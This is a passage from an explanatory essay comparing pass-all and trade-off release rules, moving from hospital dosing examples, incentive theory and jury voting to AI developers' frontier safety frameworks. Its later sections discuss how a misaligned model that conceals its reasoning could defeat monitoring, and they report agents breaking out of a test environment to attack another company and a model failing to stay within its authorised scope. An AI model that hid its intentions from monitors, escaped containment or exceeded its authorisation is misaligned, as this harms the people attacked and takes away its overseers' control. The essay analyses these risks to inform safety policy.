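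This advantage depends on how likely the trial is to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the ward handles 1,000 orders, the trial reveals it less than 10% of the time. At a probability of 0.97, trying the system first would then be worth 0.35, less than the 0.40 from installing it at once. At 0.90, the hospital should withhold the system even after a trial with no problems.

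Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, derive the general rule for a system that can either classify a case now or pay for another measurement. If a wrong decision costs 1, it should decide now only when

confidence > 1 − expected cost of going on.

The expected loss from continuing includes the loss assigned to later measurements and the loss from errors that will remain after them. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1. If the next measurement adds 0.02 to the loss and would leave a 3% chance of error, continuing has an expected loss of 0.05, so the system should decide now only if it is more than 95% confident. One example is explosives detection, where most passengers need only a quick scan and a few need a slower one.

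Such a system can accept or reject at any stage. A pass-all rule can reject early but can accept only after the last test, even if the remaining tests have almost no chance of changing the decision.

More testing is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. *Precision follows the decision* (Osan, 2026) shows that this differs between batches of medicine, which manufacturers release if the average dose and the variation between units stay within a combined limit. Manufacturers had measured ten units from each of two published batches. The 95% interval for the chance of passing the release test ran from 0.993 to 1 for one batch and from 0.066 to 1 for the other. Ten units were enough to decide on the first batch, but for a batch close to the limit, where more evidence would be most useful, even 55 may not be enough.

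### When a rejection is only a delay

The hospital's threshold of 0.95 treats a false rejection as the permanent loss of a benefit of 1. Often the supplier can come back. Suppose further testing would settle whether the system is acceptable, and the wait would cost a tenth of the benefit. Rejecting a sound system now then loses only 0.1, so the threshold for immediate release becomes

19 / (19 + 0.1) = 0.995.

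A strict rule does little harm in this case because most of the benefit it withholds is only delayed. The calculation changes if waiting is dangerous, for example because patients are receiving wrong doses under the old system, or if a small supplier would run out of money before the next round of tests. A false rejection then loses nearly the full benefit, and the threshold moves back towards 0.95.

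Rules about retests also determine whether a rejection is final. McManus and Ludka cite a court case in the US state of Georgia about a rule that treated teachers as permanently unfit after they failed six assessments. The court called the rule "arbitrary and capricious" because no further training or experience could qualify them. A limit on attempts reduces the number of lucky passes, but it also makes a false rejection on the last attempt a permanent loss instead of a delay, unless candidates who have improved can apply again.

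## How people respond to a pass-all rule

The calculations so far assume that the hospital's choice of rule does not affect the quality of the components or the honesty of the reviewers. But suppliers who know the rule can adapt their work to it, and reviewers may vote differently when one rejection is enough to block a release.

### Where a supplier puts its effort

A supplier gains most under a trade-off rule by working on whichever component is cheapest to improve, but under a pass-all rule it gains only by working on components still below their cutoffs.

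Suppose a week's work adds 2 points to the calculator's score or 1 point to the alarm's, up to a maximum of 100. The calculator starts at 84, and selling the system is worth 12 weeks' work to the supplier. The hospital requires either 90 for each component or an average of 90, and its tests have no measurement error.

| Alarm's starting score | Pass-all rule: work and final scores (calculator, alarm) | Trade-off rule: work and final scores (calculator, alarm) |
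|---|---|---|
| 92 | 3 weeks; 90, 92 | 2 weeks; 88, 92 |
| 84 | 9 weeks; 90, 90 | 6 weeks; 96, 84 |
| 78 | Needs 15 weeks, so gives up | 10 weeks; 100, 80 |

When the alarm starts at 84, the supplier spends six of its nine weeks on the alarm under the pass-all rule and none under the trade-off rule. The hospital releases every system in the last column, though all of them are unsafe if safety requires both components to reach 90.

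The pass-all rule also has drawbacks. When the alarm starts at 78, the hospital gets no system, although it could have had a sound one by making the sale worth more than 15 weeks' work. In the other two cases, the supplier stops improving the calculator at exactly 90, even if patients would benefit from a better one.

Measurement error makes suppliers aim above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 90 and test scores have an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A component with a true score of 90 then passes only half the time, and an extra point raises its chance of passing by 19 percentage points. At a true score of 94, an extra point adds less than 2 percentage points, so the supplier eventually stops improving the component.

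A supplier may also neglect a component because another one is likely to fail. Suppose more work would raise the alarm's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. If the calculator has a 0.95 chance of passing, this work raises the chance of a sale by 0.38. If the calculator's chance is only 0.2, the same work raises the chance of a sale by 0.08, which may not be worth the effort.

### Work that no test measures

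Rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows this with a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor can divide attention freely between the two kinds of work, finds both equally tiring, and is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus.

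Let t₁ be the attention the contractor gives to unmeasured quality and t₂ the attention given to finishing on time. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the homeowner, with B(0, t₂) = 0 because a job done with no attention to quality is worthless. The homeowner pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured punctuality.

If α is above 0, the contractor earns more by spending time on punctuality and nothing by spending it on quality, so t₁ falls to 0 and the job is worthless. If α is below 0, the contractor ignores punctuality and also does less work. If α is exactly 0, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the time and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

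Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality buyers can specify and check more easily, often do. They admit that another explanation is plausible, since homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void such a clause.

The dosing system has the same problem if the hospital has no test for whether clinicians understand the alarm's messages. If the hospital offered a bonus for every point on the other tests, the supplier would put all its effort into those tests and none into the messages. With a cutoff, the supplier has a reason to work on a component only until it passes. If the supplier is willing to work for ten weeks and needs six to reach the cutoffs, it has four weeks left for the messages. If the hospital raised the cutoffs until reaching them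 took all ten weeks, the supplier would have no time left for the messages, just as with the bonus.

The hospital could also give the messages to a separate team. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong incentive for one worker does not distract the other. They also find that rewarding a measured task is more attractive when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier, for example if teaching basic skills helped a teacher develop pupils' thinking.

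### Several teams and the weakest link

When a different team builds each component, each team's reward depends on the other teams' work. In a **weakest-link game**, the lowest contribution determines the result for everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such games in 1983 with the example of an island where each resident builds part of the sea wall and the lowest part determines whether the island floods.

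Suppose three teams build the calculator, the link and the alarm. Careful work costs a team 4 and always produces an acceptable component, while careless work costs nothing and never does. Each team receives 10 if the hospital releases the system. If all three teams are careful, each gains 6, and a team that became careless would get nothing. If all three are careless, each gains nothing, and a team that became careful would lose 4. Both are equilibria, meaning no team can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

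A team should be careful only if it thinks the chance that both of the others will be careful is at least 0.4. If it thinks each will be careful with probability 0.6, independently, the chance that both will be is 0.36, so it should be careless. A probability of 0.6 would be enough if there were only one other team, but with nine others the team would need to put the probability for each at about 0.9. A pass-all rule can therefore lead to a bad system even when every team would prefer to do good work.

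A k-of-n rule weakens the incentive in a different way. If the hospital required only two of the three components to be acceptable, a team that expected the other two teams to be careful could save its 4 and still collect 10. Under the pass-all rule, no team can rely on the others in this way.

Testing the components one at a time and announcing each result solves the coordination problem in this example. If the first two components have passed, the third team gains 6 by being careful. Once the first component has passed, the second team can foresee that the third will be careful, and the first team can foresee that both later teams will be. The hospital could also pay each team for its own component or make one supplier responsible for all three.

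### Reviewers who can each block a release

Reviewers adapt to the rule too. Suppose several teams test the same alarm and the hospital installs it only if all approve. A team's vote changes the outcome only when every other team approves, and those approvals are evidence that the alarm is acceptable. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false release, and acquitting a guilty one to a false rejection.

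In the alarm example described earlier, each of the three tests passes 90% of acceptable alarms and 20% of unacceptable ones, and 10% of alarms are unacceptable. The teams vote at the same time, without discussing their results. If one team's test fails and the other two teams approve because their tests passed, the alarm is acceptable with probability 0.958, above the release threshold of 0.95. A team that wants the best result for the hospital should therefore approve the alarm despite its own failed test. With only two teams, one pass and one failure leave the probability below the threshold, so a team whose test failed should reject the alarm.

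The three teams can't all approve every time, though, because their approvals would then carry no information. In equilibrium, a team whose test fails approves with some probability s. Its overall chance of approving is then G = 0.9 + 0.1s for an acceptable alarm and B = 0.2 + 0.8s for an unacceptable one. With n teams, a team whose test fails is indifferent between approving and rejecting when

9 × (0.1/0.8) × (G/B)ⁿ⁻¹ = 19.

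The 9 is the prior odds that the alarm is acceptable, 0.1/0.8 is the effect of the team's own failed test, and (G/B)ⁿ⁻¹ is the effect of the other teams' approvals. The 19 is the release threshold expressed as odds.

| Teams, all of which must approve | Share of failed tests that teams override | False releases | False rejections | False rejections if teams vote honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 1.1% | 27% | 27% |
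| 5 | 32% | 2.1% | 29% | 41% |
| 10 | 63% | 3.0% | 31% | 65% |
| 20 | 81% | 3.5% | 32% | 88% |

Adding teams makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that, similarly, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant under a unanimity rule, and that many other rules, including a simple majority, do better. In the hospital's case, requiring seven approvals out of ten would reduce false releases to 0.1% and false rejections to 1.3%, and no team would gain by voting against its own test.

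The high error rates come more from the unanimity rule than from the teams' strategy. If ten teams voted honestly, the hospital would almost never make a false release but would reject 65% of acceptable alarms. The teams reduce the hospital's expected loss by overriding some of their failed tests, although this makes false releases more common.

### Replies from juries and the laboratory

Real jurors talk to one another, and in many courts a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan added these features to the model in a 1997 working paper and then in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000). With either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions. Unanimity then minimises the chance of error and gives higher expected utility than any other voting rule.

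The hospital example shows why a new trial matters. Suppose a split vote leads to a new review by three other teams, who vote honestly and must all approve. A team whose test has failed, and which expects the other two to approve, no longer has to choose between installing the alarm and rejecting it for good. Installing it at a probability of 0.958 is worth 0.16, while a new review is worth about 0.69 if the delay causes no loss, so the team should report its failed test.

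If the three teams share their results before they vote, they can all see when two of the three tests have passed. If they also all accept the threshold of 0.95, they will agree to install the alarm, just as they would under a majority rule.

This is less likely to work if the teams disagree about the threshold. Suppose one team wants a probability of at least 0.97 and a second would accept 0.90. The second team knows that if it admits to a failed test, the first will veto an alarm that the second thinks the hospital should install, so the second team has a reason to hide the failure. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

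Laboratory experiments support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction about individual votes better than their prediction about verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and let some groups deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence. But wrong convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction about verdicts.

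One possible reason is that a single honest voter can block a unanimous verdict. In the example with ten teams, false releases would fall from 3.0% to 0.8% if one team always voted according to its own test and the others kept to their strategy. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt than earlier experiments, and found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. It also cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione that voting one after another can lead to the same equilibrium as voting simultaneously, so having reviewers vote in turn may not solve the problem.

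The hospital could instead use a majority rule and let any team cast a veto. A team could then record a failed test as an ordinary vote against the alarm and keep its veto for strong evidence, such as a fault it can reproduce. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that a majority rule with veto power performed better than unanimity, as theory predicts.

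All these models assume that the reviewers want the right decision. If a supplier can bribe or threaten them one at a time, requiring unanimity offers some protection because the supplier has to win over all of them. But *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a unanimous verdict by judges is suspect if outside influence may have reached the whole panel.

### Suppliers who know the order of the tests

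A supplier can also take advantage of a known sequence of tests. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study a "zig-zag" strategy, in which candidates change their features between tests because they need to pass each test only once.

Their worked example could describe an alarm with two settings, sensitivity x and filtering y, which both start at 0. The hospital first tests for false alarms, which increase with sensitivity and decrease with filtering. The alarm passes this test if 4y − 3x ≥ 1. The hospital then tests whether the alarm is sensitive enough, which requires x ≥ 1. The cost of each change is the straight-line distance between the old and new settings.

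If the hospital runs both tests on the same version, the supplier's cheapest choice is to set x and y both to 1, at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the supplier can raise y to 0.25, pass the false-alarm test, and then raise x to 1, at a total cost of 1.25. But 4y − 3x is now −2, so the alarm would fail the false-alarm test if the hospital ran it again.

The more directly the tests conflict, the more a supplier can save by taking them in sequence. Cohen and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two costs has no upper limit. They also identify cases in which the sequence gives no advantage. With two features and two tests, this happens when moving directly towards a pass on one test never lowers the score on the other. With more features and tests, it happens when increasing a feature never turns a pass into a fail. The supplier of an alarm for which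 more of every feature is better therefore gains nothing from zig-zagging.

Testing everything at once removes the advantage because one version must meet every requirement. The hospital can still run the tests on different days if the supplier can't change the alarm between them. Testing a single version also guards against repairs that make the alarm fail a test it had already passed. But it does not stop all manipulation. Cohen and colleagues assume that the changes improve only the test results, as when someone opens a credit card to raise a credit score. A supplier that can spend 1.41 can still pass both tests at once without deserving to.

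Their defence is to raise every cutoff by the largest total change a candidate can make to their features, measured as a distance in the same units, so that no unqualified candidate can pass. Under mild conditions on the tests, no other set of linear cutoffs with this property lets more qualified candidates pass. With these higher cutoffs, testing in sequence lets more qualified candidates through than testing everything at once, because many of them also have to change their features to pass, and the sequence reduces the total change they need. But a qualified candidate who can't change their features enough may fail.

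The analysis assumes that candidates know every test exactly and that the tests make no mistakes when nobody manipulates them. Cohen and colleagues leave open how vulnerable real screening processes are.

### Fixing the rule before the results arrive

The people who apply the rule may also want a particular answer. Suppose the hospital requires an average of 95, and the calculator, link and alarm score 99, 97 and 86. With equal weights the average is 94, so the system fails. After seeing the scores, a manager who wants to install the system could argue that the alarm matters less than the other two. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 95.6, so the system passes.

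A pass-all rule with a cutoff of 90 has no weights to adjust, but the manager can still lower the alarm's cutoff to 85, or treat the link and the alarm as a single component, whose average score is 91.5. The manager could also dispute the failures. An alarm that has to catch 99% of dangerous orders fails if it catches 196 out of 200. If someone reclassifies three of the four misses as invalid test orders, it passes with 196 out of 197.

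The hospital could also prevent the change of weights by fixing them in writing before the tests, so much of the benefit of commitment comes from settling the rule early, whichever rule it is. But a change to the pass-all rule is harder to disguise. Under that rule, someone who wants to install this system has to excuse a failed alarm, which is more conspicuous than moving a weight from 0.33 to 0.2.

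Whether the hospital should commit to a rigid rule depends on how far it trusts the person who would otherwise decide. Suppose a third of systems have a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, a third have 0.90 and a third have 0.70. A manager who uses the correct threshold of 0.95 releases only the best third, which is worth 0.27 per system considered. A manager who is under pressure to release and uses a threshold of 0.80 also releases the middle third, which lowers the value to −0.07. A rigid rule that wrongly rejects a quarter of the best systems and releases none of the others is worth 0.20. The hospital should therefore prefer the rigid rule to the manager under pressure, but not to the manager who uses the correct threshold.

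A fixed pass-all rule gives suppliers and managers more reason to argue about the cutoffs before testing and about individual failures afterwards. The hospital can have people with no stake in the sale set the cutoffs. It can also ask assessors to decide whether a test order was valid before they learn whether the alarm caught it.

Some people will cheat to pass. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A cluster of scores just above the cutoff might be a sign of cheating, but honest suppliers who stop work as soon as they expect to pass would produce the same pattern.

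## How AI developers and regulators combine release requirements

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their release rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework usually lists the dangers a model could pose, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards the company will then need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The best-known frameworks require safeguards against every serious danger, but some also let a company relax a requirement when a competitor is less careful.

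### OpenAI's rule for each danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches High only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too.

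For category j, let cⱼ be 1 if the model reaches High and 0 if it does not, and let sⱼ be 1 if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may release the model only if, in every category,

cⱼ = 0 or sⱼ = 1.

This rule requires a pass in every category, so excellent protection against biological misuse does not make up for poor protection against cyberattacks. The safeguards differ by category.

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
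|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

Within a category, OpenAI can let one safeguard make up for another. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm, it might argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. If the model doesn't refuse reliably, better monitoring could compensate.

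The framework's criteria for tracking a danger provide a reason to treat the categories separately. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No improvement elsewhere in the model would reverse such harm, so it is close to a non-compensable failure.

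But OpenAI does not put a number on "sufficiently". Suppose a failed safeguard would cause $200 billion in damage. If releasing the model is worth $10 billion, the release threshold is 200/210, or 0.952. If it is worth $1 billion, the threshold is 0.995. A company could call its safeguards sufficient at either level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework is not much of a commitment.

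Judging each category separately also doesn't establish whether the total risk is acceptable. If each of the three categories had a 2% chance of inadequate safeguards, independently of the others, the chance of a failure in at least one would be about 6%. A company that accepted up to a 5% chance in each category would release this model, but one that applied the 5% limit to the total would not.

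OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A failed requirement is supposed to block release, but the people who decide whether it has failed also run the business. The group's listed criteria for judging safeguards include the risk that other companies' models already pose, but not the benefits of release.

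### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Expected-loss reasoning supports such an exception only when the two models could cause the same harm. Suppose a false release would cause a loss of 19, but attackers could do half of that damage with the competitor's model. OpenAI's release then adds a loss of only 9.5, and with a benefit of 1 the release threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If the competitor's model causes an unrelated harm, that harm happens whether or not OpenAI releases its own model, so it does not justify lowering the threshold.

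The condition about staying more protective prevents a company from becoming the least careful developer, but it also lets one careless company lower the minimum for everyone else. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies were doing. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, 2026, *The end of voluntary pauses*).

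This exception does not let strong safeguards against one danger make up for weak safeguards against another. It concerns the cost of holding back, which the dosing example set at 0. If a pause lets a less careful company take the lead, with an expected harm of h, then pausing is worth −h. Going ahead is at least as good when P × B − (1 − P) × L ≥ −h, which gives

P ≥ (L − h) / (L + B).

If L is 19 and B is 1, the threshold is 0.95 when h is 0, 0.85 when h is 2, and 0.45 when h is 10. An unconditional pledge treats h as 0, which is too strict if a pause would let someone more dangerous take the lead. But under the exception the decision depends heavily on h, and a company that wants to go ahead has a commercial reason to overestimate h and also a reason to underestimate its own lead.

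OpenAI wants developers to agree that nobody will build more powerful systems until they can demonstrate sufficient safeguards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for common standards. If every developer kept to the same limit, h would be close to 0 and the threshold would return to 0.95.

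OpenAI's leaders also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They therefore treat losing control as worse than forgoing all the benefits, just as the hospital treats a false release as worse than withholding the system. This ranking does not determine how small the chance of losing control must be before they go ahead.

### Google DeepMind and the EU code

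Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Under the February 2025 version, the company makes a model generally available only after a governance body has accepted a safety case for each level the model has reached. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring acceptance at each level is also a pass-all rule, although DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

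A pass-all rule covers only the components on its list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the three risk categories leave out combinations such as misuse with misalignment. For example, a criminal might give a model a harmful task that the model then secretly extends. The model could pass separate tests for each danger without anyone having examined this case. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5.

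The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits signatories to proceed only if they find both each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable. In the example with three risks of 2%, a developer with a 5% limit could not proceed, because the overall risk would exceed the limit. The chapter is for developers whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. They can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

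Under the code, developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them to their own models. The AI Office therefore has a framework to check, but no common figure that every model must meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its framework under the code and the document that California's law on frontier AI requires. Because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, a developer with a vaguer framework gives the state fewer grounds for a fine.

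Many of these documents are vague on the points that determine whether a failure blocks release. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. They recommend linked thresholds, which require a model's safeguards to reach a given level of effectiveness once the model reaches a given level of risk. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, they recommend that the company pause development or deployment.

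Stelling and colleagues calculated the overall scores in that study, which ranged from 8% to 34%, with a trade-off rule that combined 65 weighted criteria, so a company could make up for an undefined risk tolerance with good transparency. That is reasonable for comparing documents, but the total does not show whether any company's release rule is adequate. The scores also measure whether a commitment appears in the framework, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic scored highest and later dropped its pledge to pause.

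### Separate requirements or back-ups

Developers also have to decide how to combine several safeguards against the same danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI regards as a long-term aim. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the safeguards the company was strengthening: alignment, which aims to make the model behave as intended; containment, which restricts what it can reach; and monitoring, which checks for harmful behaviour.

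A safety case must show that all three work if they are separate requirements, or that they are unlikely to fail together if they back one another up.

| What it takes to cause harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Any one safeguard fails, with independent failures | 27% |
| All three fail, with independent failures | 0.1% |
| All three fail, but monitoring fails for half of misaligned models | 0.5% |
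| The same, with no containment | 5% |

The third row accounts for models that hide their intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its written reasoning that it intends to cheat. A misaligned model that conceals its plans could therefore defeat two safeguards at once. This would be a common-cause failure, the same kind that weakens back-up alarms. Testing monitors on models that reason openly would not reveal this, so developers would need to test all the safeguards together on deliberately misaligned models.

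OpenAI mostly treats its safeguards as back-ups for one another. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions for redundancy. In November 2026, the company said it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. That is a trade-off rule within each stage. But a model must also pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage, so the stages together form a pass-all rule.

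OpenAI also has some fixed minimums. After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it concluded that it should not rely on containment alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools, however well the other safeguards work. The incident is good evidence that one safeguard can fail, which supports having more than one. It does not show how much combined protection is enough, and OpenAI leaves that to its reviewers' judgment.

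A safeguard that serves as a back-up during training may become a requirement at release. In the table, removing containment raises the chance of harm from 0.5% to 5%. To bring it back to 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the chance that alignment has failed from 10% to 1%. A result good enough to continue training inside a sandbox may therefore be far too weak for public release.

DeepMind's safety case shows how much can depend on the claim that one protection backs up another. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both expert-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the model has a 0.9 probability of lacking each ability, and the two probabilities are independent, it has a 0.99 probability of lacking at least one.

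The external reviewers questioned whether stealth is necessary. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Nobody acted covertly in either case. If a model could do similar damage without stealth, DeepMind's argument would rest on situational awareness alone, and the 0.99 would fall to 0.90. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a misaligned model would succeed in the same way, but DeepMind still needs evidence for its assumption that stealth is necessary before it can treat the two inabilities as back-ups.

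### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI reached different decisions on two related models in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for release rather than ruling release out.

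This is consistent with a pass-all rule, because a dangerous capability creates a requirement for the safeguards to meet and is not itself a failed component. The timing was less satisfactory. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version of the framework was in preparation. A company that writes requirements while testing the model that has to meet them can more easily adjust those requirements to fit the results.

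OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

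OpenAI rejected the model because it failed to stay within scope, whatever its other strengths. This does not prove that OpenAI used a pass-all rule, because a trade-off rule that gave enough weight to alignment would have led to the same decision. The two rules would differ on a model that narrowly failed an alignment test but had excellent monitoring and limited access. OpenAI could also keep working on the model, and a stricter threshold is justified when rejection only means delay.

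### A deployment standard with a minimum on every dimension

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a common rule that regulators could apply to any AI system. It would score each proposed deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, a system must by default reach a minimum score on all five. If human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also be above the minimum. As with other pass-all rules based on uncertain tests, each added minimum makes it harder for a sound system to pass.

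Regulators could choose a weighted total for low-risk administrative uses. For national security, they could rank the dimensions so that control and auditability come first. They would have to record the rule and its version in advance, which makes it harder to change the weights after seeing the scores. They can also approve a system with conditions, such as a mandatory human veto.

Saparning's formula compares the lowest of the five scores with a set of thresholds that can differ between dimensions, but it should compare each score only with its own threshold. Suppose control needs 90 and auditability needs 60, and a system scores 95 and 70. The system meets both minimums, but it would fail if its lowest score had to reach every threshold, because 70 is below 90. The risk score must also be scaled so that 100 is the safest, because otherwise the rule would require a minimum level of risk.

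Saparning defends the strict rule by comparison with aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where one critical failure is enough to ground a plane or keep a device off the market. The comparison supports setting minimums, but it does not show what they should be or explain why the level of risk should determine whether trade-offs are allowed. The size of the possible loss determines how confident a regulator should be, but the case for a weighted total depends on whether a gain in one dimension reduces the harm from a failure in another. For example, excellent logs do not make an office program useful if it never sends the invitations it drafts, even though the program is low-risk.

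### Mixtures that every reviewer accepts

Sometimes no available system meets every reviewer's minimum. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) ask whether a random mixture of systems could meet them all. For example, a developer might send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a very robust one. Each reviewer scores every system from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches that reviewer's minimum.

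In one example, each of three options fails for at least one of three reviewers, but a mixture that uses option A 25% of the time, option B 60% and option C 15% satisfies all the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Option A | Option B | Option C | Mixture | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.3 |

The developer does not need to know these scores. Choo and colleagues design methods in which the developer only asks reviewers whether they would accept a proposed mixture. If a reviewer accepts option B but rejects option C, their answer changes from no to yes exactly once as the developer gradually shifts the mixture from C to B. By finding enough points where the answer changes, the developer can work out every mixture the reviewer would accept. To ask fewer questions, the developer does this only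 for reviewers who reject the current proposal.

The method either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. For instance, if two reviewers each require a different option to be chosen at least 60% of the time, no mixture can satisfy both. When no acceptable mixture exists, the developer should add safer options instead of continuing to search.

Requiring every reviewer's approval is a pass-all rule, but each reviewer allows good results from one option to offset bad results from another. Choo and colleagues adopt this offsetting assumption from expected-utility theory and take the reviewers' minimums as given. The assumption is reasonable when harms are small and add up over many requests, such as occasional unhelpful answers, but much less reasonable when a single request could cause a disaster. Even if 10% of requests went to the riskier model, an attacker who sent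 the same request 20 times would have an 88% chance of reaching it at least once.

Mixing can also hide the fact that every option has a failed component. Suppose the hospital could choose among twenty versions of a dosing system, each with twenty components, and a different component had failed in each version. If the hospital picked a version at random, each component would work with probability 0.95. Twenty reviewers who each required a probability of at least 0.95 for their own component would all approve, although every version would cause the full loss of 19.
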